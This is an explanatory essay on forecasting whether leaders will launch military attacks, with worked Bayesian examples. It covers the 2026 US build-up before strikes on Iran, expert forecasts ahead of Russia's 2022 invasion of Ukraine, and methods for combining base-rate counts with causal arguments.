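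A threat on social media is weak evidence when the leader loses little by dropping it. In January 2026 Trump promised to get Greenland "the hard way" if Denmark would not make a deal. Later that month he gave up his tariff threats over the island and ruled out taking it by force, according to Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026).

Sending a carrier costs more than making a threat, but a bluffer would also send carriers first, because everyone notices them. Preparations are better evidence of an attack when they frighten the target less and are useful mainly once fighting starts. Sempere (2026) reported in Sentinel's weekly posts that in early February some US officials argued that only a limited strike was possible soon, because a larger campaign would need more air defences to protect American troops and Israel from retaliation. Over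 the next week the United States moved Patriot and THAAD anti-missile batteries into the region. A president who only wanted to scare Iran would have needed them less, but he would still have had some use for them, because a frightened Iran might have struck first.

Some preparations are hard to keep up. The second carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, had left port in June 2025. The navy had already extended its deployment once, and its crew had expected to be home in March. Keeping the ship on station gets harder every month, which suggests a decision is close but doesn't show which way it will go.

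Secrecy also helps distinguish a bluff from a planned attack. A bluffer wants the target to see the preparations, while an attacker who values surprise wants to hide them, so a preparation that leaks against the leader's wishes should raise the estimate more than one he announces. However, it is hard to tell a real leak from a planted one.

Lists of wars and interventions leave out the build-ups that ended quietly, so most likelihood ratios for warning signs are informed guesses.

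### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters who multiply together the ratios for several signs can overstate the chance of an attack if the signs share a cause. Suppose a carrier, a squadron of fighters, a fleet of tanker aircraft and an anti-missile battery each have a ratio of 3. Multiplying gives 81, which raises a 2% chance to 62%. But the four deployments may all follow from one order to prepare for a possible strike. If leaders give that order four times as often before an attack as otherwise, and the deployments follow automatically, the combined ratio is 4 and the chance is 7.5%.

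The likelihood ratio for each new sign should take the earlier signs as given. If tankers follow the carrier in 90% of build-ups that end in an attack and in 60% of those that don't, their arrival has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, no matter how rarely tankers are deployed in ordinary times.

American F-22 fighters show how large the difference can be. According to Sempere, observers spotted them in Britain on February 17, 2026 for the first time since June 2025, when they had arrived three or four days before the strikes on Iran. They had appeared before the only previous strike and in none of the roughly 34 weeks since. Laplace's rule turns that record into a 2/3 chance of seeing them in the week before a strike and a 1/36 chance in any other week, for a ratio of 24. That would be very strong evidence on its own, but their arrival should have raised the odds of a strike by much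 less than a factor of 24, because the United States was already moving a large part of its air force towards Iran and F-22s would probably have gone along whether Trump meant to attack or only to threaten it.

News reports multiply in the same way, and ten accounts that post about the same aircraft provide no more evidence than one. When the price of a contract on a US strike on Iran jumped on Polymarket on February 18, MNI's *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets* attributed much of the speculation to social media accounts that track military movements and to one Axios report.

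A second kind of double counting is harder to notice because it starts with a sensible choice of reference class. In the 1,000 disputes above, a forecaster could look only at the 69 with a build-up and start from 29%. Multiplying the odds by 20 for the build-up would then wrongly raise the estimate to 89%, because the 29% already accounts for it. From there, the forecaster should adjust only for features that distinguish this case from the other 68, such as the size of the build-up or the state of negotiations.

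Forecasters who use a market price as their prior also risk counting evidence twice. If traders have already reacted to an aircraft carrier's departure, adjusting the price for that departure counts it again.

### Iran, as seen on January 5, 2026

To estimate the probability that the United States would strike Iran by June 30, 2026, a forecaster first counts past strikes. American forces had struck Iranian soil once, in June 2025, hitting three sites in one operation. The table applies the rule for a fixed observation period, which adds one virtual event, to records with three different starting points. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to move each estimate to 35%, the Polymarket price at the time.

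| Start of the record | Length in years | Chance of a strike by June 30 | Ratio needed to reach 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, November 1979 | 46.2 | 2.1% | 26 |
| Trump's first term, counting only his years in office | 5.0 | 17% | 2.6 |
| Trump's second term, January 2025 | 0.96 | 56% | 0.43 |

The count excludes several US military actions involving Iran because none was an air or missile strike on Iranian soil. In 1980 American troops landed in the Iranian desert in a failed attempt to rescue the embassy hostages. The US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and in 1988 it shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. In 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Counting the two attacks on platforms would raise the first estimate from 2.1% to 4.1%, still far from the other two estimates.

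The contract was slightly broader than the count. It paid out on any American drone, missile or air strike on Iranian territory, including embassies and consulates, according to *Trump's Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran* (Verma, 2026), so a strike on an Iranian consulate in another country would have been enough.

Neither the record since 1979 nor the record since January 2025 is a good prior on its own. The longer record consists mostly of years under presidents who chose not to bomb Iran. The recent one covers less than a year, and the virtual event counts for as much as the real one. Without the virtual event, the estimate falls from 56% to 33%. The recent record also already reflects Trump's greater willingness to strike than his predecessors, so raising the estimate again for his temperament would count the same fact twice.

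Recent news pointed towards a strike. *Mass Protests in Iran* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), recounts that protests began on December 28 and spread to most of the country within about a week. Trump warned that he would intervene if the government harmed protesters, and security forces fired on them anyway. Then on January 3 American forces seized Maduro. In the 24 hours before Verma's report, the price of a strike by January 31 rose from 10% to 18%, and that of a strike by the end of March rose from 21% to 28%. Those moves imply likelihood ratios of 2.0 and 1.5. Maduro's seizure can't account for all of the increase, since news from Iran kept arriving the same weekend.

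There was also evidence on the other side. The administration had justified the raid on Caracas partly by saying that Latin America "is not the Middle East", and in June 2025 it had stopped after one night of bombing. A forecaster who started from 17% and gave the protests, the threats and the raid a combined likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 would have reached 29% to 38%, close to the market's 35%. That is a reasonable estimate, although it is easy to choose a ratio of 2 or 3 after seeing the market's figure.

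### Seven weeks of signs

From January 12, Sentinel's forecasters gave a probability of an American strike by the end of March in most of their weekly posts. This probability would fall even in a week without news, because less time would remain for a strike, so inferring a likelihood ratio from each change requires adjusting for that fall. The third column of the table shows what each forecast would have become by the next date if the risk had stayed constant, and the fourth compares the odds of that adjusted forecast with the odds of the new one.

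| Date | Forecast | Previous forecast, with no news | Implied ratio | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | 59% | – | – | Crackdown kills at least 572 protesters; Trump considers intervening |
| January 19 | 34% | 56% | 0.41 | Iran halts executions and protests fade; a carrier sets out |
| January 26 | 66% | 31% | 4.3 | The carrier and more fighters arrive; Trump says Iran needs new leaders |
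| February 2 | 52% | 62% | 0.67 | Trump says talks are under way; air defences are still short |
| February 16 | 48% | 43% | 1.2 | Talks open in Oman; a second carrier gets its orders |
| February 23 | 66% | 42% | 2.7 | Many more aircraft arrive; Trump hints at a decision within ten days |

The forecast probability of a strike on Iran fell most sharply in the week the carrier set out. In mid-January, the most likely reason for a strike was the killing of protesters, and that reason weakened when Iran called off planned executions of protesters. The forecasters gave this more weight than the carrier's departure, which seems right, since Trump could have ordered a strike without the carrier.

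The jump a week later is harder to justify. Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the *Abraham Lincoln* and three other warships had reached the Middle East by January 26. But Sentinel had already written on January 19 that the carrier was about four days from striking range. Its arrival was nearly certain whether or not Trump meant to attack, so it should have had a ratio close to 1. Trump's call for new leadership in Tehran and the extra F-15 fighters were new, but 4.3 is a high ratio for those two developments, especially since Trump also said "maybe we won't have to use it". Some of the jump probably came from double counting, or from correcting a forecast that had been too low the week before.

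Sentinel's way of combining forecasts may have added to the swings. Sentinel told a reader that its published figure is the geometric mean of the individual estimates, and that the range beside it runs from the lowest to the highest. A geometric mean of probabilities gives extra weight to low estimates. If two forecasters put the chance of a strike at 50% and 90%, the geometric mean is 67% for a strike and 22% for no strike, which add up to only 89%. The estimates ran from 20% to 70% on January 19 and from 50% to 78% on January 26, so part of the rise came from the lowest estimates disappearing.

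The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a rough test for overreaction. Someone who updates correctly can't predict the direction of their next change, so the squared changes in their forecast, up to the final 0 or 1, should on average add up to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. Starting from 59%, that is 0.24. Sentinel's squared changes, including the last step from 66% to 100%, add up to 0.33. That suggests some overreaction, but a single sequence can exceed the average by this much through luck.

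Over the whole period, the signs moved the estimate less than the headlines might suggest. With no news, the January 12 estimate of 59% would have fallen to 34% by February 23. Sentinel's 66% implies that the signs together multiplied the odds of a strike by about 3.8. *US prepares to strike Iran* (Centre for Risk Analysis, 2026) reports that in those six weeks the United States assembled its largest air and sea force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One reason the estimate did not rise more is that forecasters had partly expected the buildup, since anyone who gave a strike a 59% chance in January was already assuming that the forces to carry it out would arrive.

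### The last forecast before the war

By February 23 the *Ford* was in the Mediterranean and at least 60 fighters were at a base in Jordan. Sempere reported that the United States had about three times as many aircraft in place as it had used in June 2025. NUS Middle East Institute's *Your Weekly Guide* (2026), from the National University of Singapore, cited reports that the military could strike as early as that weekend but that Trump had not made a final decision. There were also reasons to expect a delay. Britain and Jordan were reportedly refusing to let the United States launch strikes from their territory, and one senior official said the full force would not be in position until mid-March.

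Sentinel's forecasters put the chance of a strike at 38% by March 8, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. Dividing each stretch by its length gives the risk they saw per day:

| Period | Chance of a strike on a given day, if none has happened yet |
|---|---|
| February 24 to March 8 | 3.6% |
| March 9 to March 31 | 2.6% |
| April 1 to June 30 | 0.5% |

The risk was concentrated in the first five weeks, presumably because the forces couldn't wait indefinitely and Trump had set himself a deadline. The earlier table assumes constant risk, so it is only approximate. If a strike was most likely early on, a quiet week should have lowered the forecasts further than the third column shows, and the true ratios were somewhat higher.

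The week's news raised the chance of a strike soon more than the chance of one in the long run. On February 16 the forecasters had put the chance of a strike at 48% by the end of March and 69% by the end of June. Allowing for the week that had passed, the new forecasts imply a ratio of 2.7 for the shorter window but only 1.8 for the longer one. Polymarket prices had shown the same pattern in January, with a higher ratio for the end of that month than for the end of March.

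The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence had to be. With the three counts updated to February 23, reaching 79% requires a likelihood ratio of about 250 for the record since 1979, 27 for Trump's years in office and 5 for his second term. The record since 1979 can't support a ratio of 250 for the build-up, because it contains only about 91 half-years without a strike. Even if none of them had seen a comparable build-up, Laplace's rule would put the chance of one in a peaceful half-year at 1 in 93, which limits the ratio to 93 and the forecast to 58%. Raising it to 79% would take other evidence, such as Trump's deadline.

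A forecaster could instead have started from build-ups under the same president. Trump's second term had two obvious ones, before the strikes of June 2025 and before the raid on Caracas, and both ended in an attack. Laplace's rule then gives 75% for the next build-up, close to Sentinel's figure for June, with no further adjustment for the carriers. But two cases are very few, and these come to mind because they ended in attacks.

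The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday, February 28. RANE's *The Weekly Rundown* (2026) reports that the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and top military leaders. Sentinel's forecast of 3.6% a day implied about a 17% chance of a strike within those five days.

It isn't clear how far Sentinel's forecasters were ahead of the market. On March 2 Sempere compared their 66% for a strike before April with a Polymarket figure of 20.5%. But on February 18, five days before Sentinel's forecast, MNI had reported a market price of 60% for a strike by March 31. The price may already have reacted to the same aircraft movements in the two days before that report. The 20.5% may belong to a contract with a nearer deadline, and if the market price for March 31 was still around 60%, the two forecasts were almost the same.

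The last public sign before the war made an attack seem less likely. On Friday, February 27, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between the two governments, said that the talks had made significant progress and that Iran had agreed to give up its stock of enriched uranium. That news justified lowering the estimate, but only a little, because a leader who has decided to attack may keep negotiating to preserve surprise. Ship deployments are also inconclusive, since a leader may continue them after deciding not to attack.

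## Can a decision be predicted from what it would cost the leader?

Ship movements and peace talks can fit either a bluff or an attack, so forecasters often ask whether an attack would make sense for the leader. Many experts asked this about Vladimir Putin in the winter of 2021–22, as Russian troops massed around Ukraine for the second time in a year, and wrongly concluded that he would not invade because it would do him far too much harm. He invaded on February 24, 2022, and it did harm him a great deal.

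### The argument and its premises

A *cost-benefit prediction* is a forecast that a leader will or will not act because of what the act would gain or cost. The experts' argument about Ukraine had three premises:

1. An invasion would be very costly for Russia and for Putin.
2. Putin could know this.
3. Putin weighed costs as the experts did.

They concluded that he would not invade. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an act can be very costly and still look better than the alternative. A leader who simply compares the two will attack if

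pV − C > S

where p is the chance of winning, V is what victory is worth to him, C is the cost of fighting, and S is what he expects if he does nothing. Say V is 100, p is 0.7, C is 60 and S is 20. Attacking is worth 10, so he stays at home. If he thinks his chance of winning is 0.9 and the cost is 50, attacking is worth 40 and he goes to war. He also goes to war on the original figures if doing nothing is worth only 5 to him. An analyst who adds up sanctions and casualties has estimated C and none of the other three.

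Doubts about the premises also add up. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, so there is a 51% chance that all three hold. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 2% if they all hold and 40% if any of them fails. The overall chance is then 0.51 × 2% + 0.49 × 40%, or about 21%. Even an analyst who is 95% sure of each premise should put the chance at 7%, more than three times the 2% that the argument seems to support.

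### Why costly wars still happen

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why leaders fight wars they know will be expensive instead of settling. In his example, two states can divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each side, and both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

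If the whole prize is worth 1 and state A would win with probability p, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, where cA and cB are their costs. Any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is better for both sides than war. Higher costs widen this range, but the leaders still have to find a deal within it and trust that deal. Fearon also measures costs relative to the value of winning, so a leader who values the prize highly has a low c, even if the war will kill thousands of his soldiers.

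Rational leaders may miss a deal when each knows things about his own army and resolve that the other does not. If both states in the example are certain of victory, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They can't solve this by talking, because a weak state also has reason to claim that it is strong, and a strong one may prefer to hide its plans. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians looked down on Japan's army before the war of 1904, perhaps because the Japanese had concealed its strength.

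A deal can also fail because one side would have reason to break it later. A declining state may attack now if a rising rival can't credibly promise to leave it alone once the rival is stronger. Putin may have seen Ukraine this way. Its army was improving, and a promise by Kyiv to stay out of NATO would have lasted only until a later government reversed it.

Fearon's third reason is that some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. He finds this less convincing because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals could even draw lots for a throne, though the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the cost of peace, such as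 the expense of keeping a large army ready year after year, which lowers S in the formula above.

Fearon mostly leaves aside two kinds of leader who matter to a forecaster. The first enjoys the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, which Fearon thinks is very important in practice. The second likes to gamble. Suppose two leaders must divide $100, and each values money in proportion to its square. If $100 is worth 100 points to a leader, a certain $50 is worth only 25. An even chance of winning everything in a war is worth 50, minus 20 for the damage from war, which leaves 30. Each leader would therefore accept no less than about $55, so they could not divide the $100 peacefully. Fearon doubts that many leaders are like this and names Hitler as a possible exception.

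### What the experts said about Ukraine

Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, examined why so many experts were wrong about whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both had thought it unlikely themselves. They read prominent English-language forecasts from late 2021 up to the invasion, along with some by Russian experts. The forecasters were scholars of war, military analysts and regional specialists, and most of the texts were short reports or media statements. Driedger and Polianskii then compared the arguments with evidence that emerged after the invasion.

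They found that forecasters overwhelmingly considered an all-out invasion improbable, and that a great many gave its cost as the reason. They don't report how many forecasts they read, so this is their judgement of the literature rather than a count.

The experts emphasized different consequences. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, described how hard it would be to occupy and govern large parts of Ukraine. Victor Mironenko, who headed a centre for Ukrainian research in Moscow, expected "another Afghanistan". Alexandra Vacroux of Harvard stressed the damage Western governments could do by cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Herberto Limas-Villers and Matthew Wallin, of the American Security Project, thought sanctions and casualties could threaten Putin's hold on power.

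Some experts defended the third premise too. The Russia scholars Samuel Greene and Graeme Robertson wrote that Putin tended to avoid risks of this kind. Harun Yilmaz, an academic editor, credited the Russian government with carefully analyzing costs and benefits. Driedger and Polianskii reply that Russia's past conduct was consistent with such an analysis but didn't show that anyone in Moscow had done one.

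### Where the argument failed

According to Driedger and Polianskii, the experts were right about the first two premises. The invasion did Russia enormous harm, and the Russian government had plenty of information suggesting that it would. Even Russia's smaller attacks on Ukraine since 2014 had led to sanctions, a more determined NATO and a stronger Ukrainian army.

Driedger and Polianskii think the experts missed two things about the Russian leadership. One was its *risk acceptance*, a willingness to gamble even when it knows the odds. Driedger's own research found that it grew from the attack on Georgia in 2008 through the seizure of Crimea in 2014 to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other was *misplaced certainty*, a belief that the outcome is more predictable, and the danger smaller, than the evidence warrants. A leader with both will be especially aggressive, because he is willing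 to take large risks and also underestimates them.

There is good evidence that the Russian leadership's certainty was misplaced. Russian officials who defected described a system in which subordinates told leaders what they wanted to hear. The heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence have said that Putin doubted the West would react forcefully, because energy prices were high and France and Germany were going through political change. Moscow also left large reserves in Western institutions, and Western governments promptly froze them. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov later said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions.

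This evidence means the second premise was weaker than the experts thought. Putin could have known the likely harm from invading, but the prediction depended on his actually knowing it. The evidence that he was willing to take risks is harder to judge because Driedger measured that willingness after the invasion, and the same decision might have seemed shrewd if Kyiv had fallen in three days.

The experts also misjudged part of the cost. They were thinking mostly of sanctions and occupation, and in the forecasts that Driedger and Polianskii read, they did not predict that Ukraine would stop an advance on Kyiv. The Intercept (2022) reported in October that US intelligence reports had predicted the city would fall within a week or two. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls expert judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality". Putin's belief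 in a quick victory was therefore close to what his opponents' analysts were predicting.

As a result, underestimating Ukraine could improve a forecast of the invasion. Hanania (2022), a political commentator, correctly predicted the war but underestimated how strongly Ukrainians would resist. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, but he also argued, wrongly, that Putin was too sensible to try. To predict the decision, a forecaster needs to know what the leader expects it to cost, and a more accurate estimate may be misleading.

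### Does adding the leader's beliefs save the method?

Driedger and Polianskii deny that the experts' failed forecast means cost-benefit reasoning is basically flawed, because nearly everything the experts missed can be included as the leader's greater willingness to take risks, higher value on controlling Ukraine or lower estimate of the cost. They accept that some decisions may still not fit, such as one made out of anger or a sense of what a great power ought to do.

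This is a good defence of using cost-benefit reasoning to explain decisions after the event. Such reasoning is much less helpful for forecasting, because an analyst who can assume any beliefs and willingness to take risks on the leader's part can make either decision look sensible. A forecaster has to estimate both beforehand, and Driedger and Polianskii concede that there was little evidence of either before the invasion. Nobody had yet published a study of how Russia's acceptance of military risk had changed over time.

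A better prediction was still possible. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) collected more than 300 publications and media contributions by analysts at four German think tanks and by four academics, from November 2021 to the eve of the invasion. On December 21, 2021, one of the analysts, Gustav Gressel, warned that Moscow was underestimating Ukraine's will to resist and would probably miscalculate because of it. Gressel was weighing costs and benefits using the leader's beliefs instead of his own, and the result pointed to war.

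Analysts who considered the leader's beliefs could still be wrong. Five days earlier, Dumitru Minzarari, another analyst based in Germany, had written that the Kremlin saw the West as weak-willed and would attack unless it got its way. Yet he considered the risk of a large conventional invasion very small, because he thought Russia was not ready for a complete break with the West.

Michaels concludes that experts in Germany gave a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. This seems to contradict Driedger and Polianskii, but the two studies covered different people. Michaels's account also includes only the warnings in the material, so it doesn't show what share of German experts expected an invasion.

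Several experts who doubted that Putin would invade stated their assumptions. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, thought the invasion might not happen if Putin understood the likely reaction at home. Frederick Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War, who called an invasion very unlikely, advised readers to look for evidence that Putin's calculations had changed. Driedger and Polianskii find that the more guarded forecasts did better. But hedged forecasts always look better after a surprise, and if Putin had sent his troops home, the confident experts would have looked wiser. A caveat is most useful with a number, such as a 30% chance that Putin expects a quick victory, because others can dispute the number and the forecaster can revise it.

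### What the crowds forecast

Public forecasting sites asked for numerical forecasts. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the site's users' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine during 2022. The table compares it with forecasts by Clay Graubard, co-founder of the forecasting site Global Guessing, and Devlen (2022). Graubard described his in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), and Devlen published his in a newsletter. The last row is a market price from *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), a roundup of prediction markets.

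| Forecaster | First forecast | Next forecast | February 12 | Last forecast before the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 35% (December 12) | 52% (January 18) | 65% | 89% (February 22) |
| Graubard | 62% (about January 1) | 88% (start of February) | Over 90% | At least 99% (February 20 or 21) |
| Devlen | 50% (February 6) | – | 75% | – |
| Insight Prediction | – | – | – | 78% (eve of the invasion) |

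The Metaculus users' advantage over the experts came mostly from changing their minds. In December they also thought an invasion less likely than not, so an expert who wrote "unlikely" that month roughly agreed with them, and many of the forecasts that Driedger and Polianskii cite date from 2021. By February 19 the users had reached 75%, so their odds of an invasion had multiplied by 5.6 in ten weeks. Those odds multiplied by another 2.7 in the next three days, during which Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent states.

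Insight Prediction, a new site where people bet real money, gave a lower probability of invasion than Metaculus at the end. Its founder, Douglas Campbell, said one large trader had bought the vast majority, and possibly all, of the shares that would pay out if Russia did not invade. There were only a handful of other traders, so this was enough to hold down the price of a bet on invasion. Even a market with nearly $400,000 in bets can therefore reflect one person's opinion.

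The definition of "invasion" also affected these numbers. On February 6 Devlen gave a 70% chance of some Russian military action but a 50% chance of a proper ground invasion. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine for the answer to be yes. Its 174 forecasters finished at 89%, but that figure may date from after the invasion began, since the question stayed open for four more days.

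Graubard's forecasts were the best in the table, but he is one person, and he attracted attention because he was right. In the same interview, Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster (someone selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments), questioned whether anyone should have gone as high as 99%, given how many things a forecaster fails to think of.

### Base rates, troops or intelligence?

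Base rates alone would have given a low forecast. Putin had ordered two invasions in about 22 years in power, of Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. With one virtual event added, that record gives a 12% chance that he would invade some neighbour in 2022. The Metaculus crowd forecast was already 35% in December 2021, so the forecasters must have used other evidence.

Graubard told 80,000 Hours that base rates had strongly influenced his early forecasts about Russia, but that he moved towards the inside view as he spent more time on the question. He also worried that the past 20 years, when the United States was the only superpower, might understate how often countries would now invade each other. De Neufville, by contrast, wished he had consulted the databases of past wars. In January he had reasoned, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He now thinks he and other good forecasters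 were *mirror imaging*, or assuming that Putin saw things as they did.

The troops were the most visible evidence. The Intercept (2022) reported in March that US intelligence had found Putin's intentions hard to determine, while Russia did little to hide its build-up. De Neufville changed his mind in February because of smaller preparations, such as supplies of blood and new rules for conscripts, which would have added little to a bluff.

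French military intelligence saw the build-up clearly but still doubted that Russia would attack. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of France's armed forces, said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would be enormously costly and that Russia had other options. Foreign policy officials in Berlin told Michaels that they too had expected the high costs to prevent an open invasion. Officials in both capitals gave more weight to the expected costs than to the evidence on the ground.

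US intelligence is harder to separate from the troop movements because the public learned about both at once. On December 3, 2021, the Washington Post reported an American assessment that Russia was planning a large offensive. A week later, RAND opened the background to its question with this claim, including the figure of 175,000 troops. Every forecast in the table came after the Post's report. Some readers discounted the assessment, and one German official told Michaels that he was skeptical of the American and British assessments because he didn't know their sources.

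The most likely explanation is that the better forecasters gave the troops and the American warnings more weight than the argument from cost. Graubard did consider costs, but from Putin's side. He judged that an invasion was not irrational given what Putin knew, and he watched for any bargain that might prevent one. His forecast fell in January while the United States and Russia were negotiating, then rose when the talks made no progress. That fits Fearon's view that war depends on whether the two sides can reach a deal. Even so, Graubard was surprised by how much the West helped Ukraine. De Neufville had expected a massive Western response, which was partly why he thought Putin might hold back.

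### Where the argument has worked

Cost-benefit prediction famously failed for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but it has also had successes. In every year from 2015 to 2021, anyone who predicted that Putin would not launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine because it would do him too much harm was right, even during the Russian build-up of spring 2021. A prediction in January 2026 that Trump would not seize Greenland by force, because attacking an ally would wreck NATO, would also have been right.

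De Neufville defends this kind of reasoning for ordinary use because people usually try to do what they think is smart, and forecasting would be nearly impossible if they were as likely to do anything else. Graubard reasoned this way when Metaculus asked whether the United States would default on its debt. He saw no need to imagine different scenarios, because no Congress would want responsibility for the economic disaster that would follow.

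These successes are weaker evidence for the cost argument than they seem, because a base rate would have given the same predictions. The United States rarely defaults, and it does not invade its allies. Testing the argument would require many cases where its predictions differed from the base rate, such as when a common act had become damaging to the leader.

The Ukrainian record gives a rough idea of how confident the experts should have been. From 2015 to 2022, the prediction of no invasion was right in seven years and wrong in one. If the true risk had been 1% a year, the chance of at least one invasion in those eight years would have been 8%. At 12% a year, it would have been 64%. The record therefore fits "probably not" much better than "almost certainly not", but it is thin evidence, and it was chosen because it contains a failure.

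The debt question was also easier to predict than Ukraine. A default would do harm quickly whatever other governments did, and hundreds of legislators would share the blame. The harm from invading Ukraine depended on how hard Ukrainians fought and how much the West helped them, so Putin could persuade himself that it would be small. He also had few people to stop him. The Intercept described a small circle of like-minded officials who did his bidding. A prediction that weighs harm against benefit is probably more reliable when the harm doesn't depend on how others respond and several people have to agree to the act.

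## How do you combine a count with a causal argument?

An argument that a war would ruin a leader, or rescue him, is evidence about what he will do, but it comes without a likelihood ratio. People make such arguments about one crisis at a time, usually one that already worries them, and rarely track which arguments proved right. A forecaster with both a count and an argument may therefore have two very different estimates and no obvious way to weigh them.

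In another invented case, a president threatens to seize a neighbour's island this year. Leaders attacked in 6 of 200 comparable disputes, so the count gives 3%. An analyst who has followed the president for years argues that his generals will overthrow him unless he wins something soon, and puts the chance of an attack at 30%.

### Start from the count and adjust

Under Bayes' rule, raising the estimate from 3% to 30% requires a likelihood ratio of 14. An equally convincing argument for war would have to be available 14 times as often before an attack as in a dispute that stayed peaceful. That is hard to believe, because many leaders with restless generals never attack anyone. If analysts could have made such an argument before 60% of attacks and in 20% of peaceful disputes, the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to 8.5%.

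Those two percentages are guesses. Analysts could measure them by reading files on past disputes, with the outcomes removed, and recording how strong the case for an attack looked. That would be slow, and the analysts would recognise the famous crises and know how they ended.

### Average the two numbers

The average of 3% and 30% is 16.5%. Many forecasters prefer to average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. With two estimates, this is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives combined odds of √(0.031 × 0.429) = 0.115, or a probability of 10.3%.

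Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They proved that averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds, or using any of a family of averages in between never scores worse than the average of the inputs' scores. For the president, any forecast from 9.5% to 17.6% meets this standard whether he attacks or not. It may still score worse than the better of the two inputs, since the 3% forecast scores better than both averages if he doesn't attack.

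The choice of average matters most when one estimate is close to zero. In October 2022, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 27%. Averaging the probabilities gives 8.2%, while averaging the log-odds gives 4.0%. If the lowest estimate had been 1% instead of 0.1%, the average of the probabilities would have risen only to 8.3%, but the log-odds average would have risen to 5.4%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest estimates before combining the rest, and published 5.3%.

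The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to giving one person so much influence. It also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of 97%, while averaging probabilities gives each one a third. Commenters on the essay replied with a lottery example in which averaging probabilities does badly. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the average probability is 1%, which is far too high.

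Experience doesn't settle the dispute either. Some of the commenters reported that averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities on Metaculus questions, but *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that plain averages of probabilities often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit noise in past data. Both findings concern many people answering the same question. A count and a causal argument are different kinds of evidence, so neither finding shows how much weight to give the count and how much to give the argument.

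### Weight each explanation

Suppose that 10 of the 200 leaders were in danger from their own generals, and 3 of those 10 attacked. That matches the analyst's 30%. The other 190 leaders also attacked 3 times, a rate of 1.6%. If the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the analyst is right about the generals, the chance of an attack is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 1.6% = 8.7%

This calculation uses 1.6% where the averages used 3%, because the 3% already includes the leaders who were in danger. Forecasters can add explanations as long as all the probabilities still sum to 1. An unlikely explanation can matter a lot if it makes an attack nearly certain. For example, moving 2 percentage points from the 75% to the possibility that the president has already given the order raises the total probability of an attack to 10.7%.

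### Build a small network

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events with arrows running from causes to effects and no loops. Each event has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. For the president, one arrow could run to "attack" from the danger he is in, and another from whether he expects a quick victory. The forecaster then fills in four numbers:

| Chance of an attack if the president... | Expects a quick victory | Expects a long war |
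|---|---|---|
| Is in danger from his generals | 54% | 6% |
| Is not in danger | 3% | 0.2% |

If there is an even chance that the leader expects a quick victory, the two rows average 30% and 1.6%, and the network again gives an 8.7% chance of an attack. The network becomes useful when the forecaster learns something about one of the causes. Suppose the leader dismisses an officer who warned him of a long war, and he is three times as likely to do this if he expects a quick victory than if he doesn't. The chance that he expects a quick victory rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of an attack rises to 12%. The forecaster only had to judge what the dismissal showed about the leader's expectations, which is easier than judging what it showed about the chance of war.

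As causes are added, a network soon needs more probabilities than we can estimate from past cases. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination of causes, and the 200 disputes include only six attacks.

### Which answer to use

| Method | What the forecaster has to add | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the count and adjust | A likelihood ratio of 3 for the argument | 8.5% |
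| Average the probabilities | Nothing | 16.5% |
| Average the log-odds | Nothing | 10.3% |
| Weight each explanation | A 25% chance that the generals threaten him | 8.7% |
| Small network, before the dismissal | The same, and an even chance that he expects a quick victory | 8.7% |

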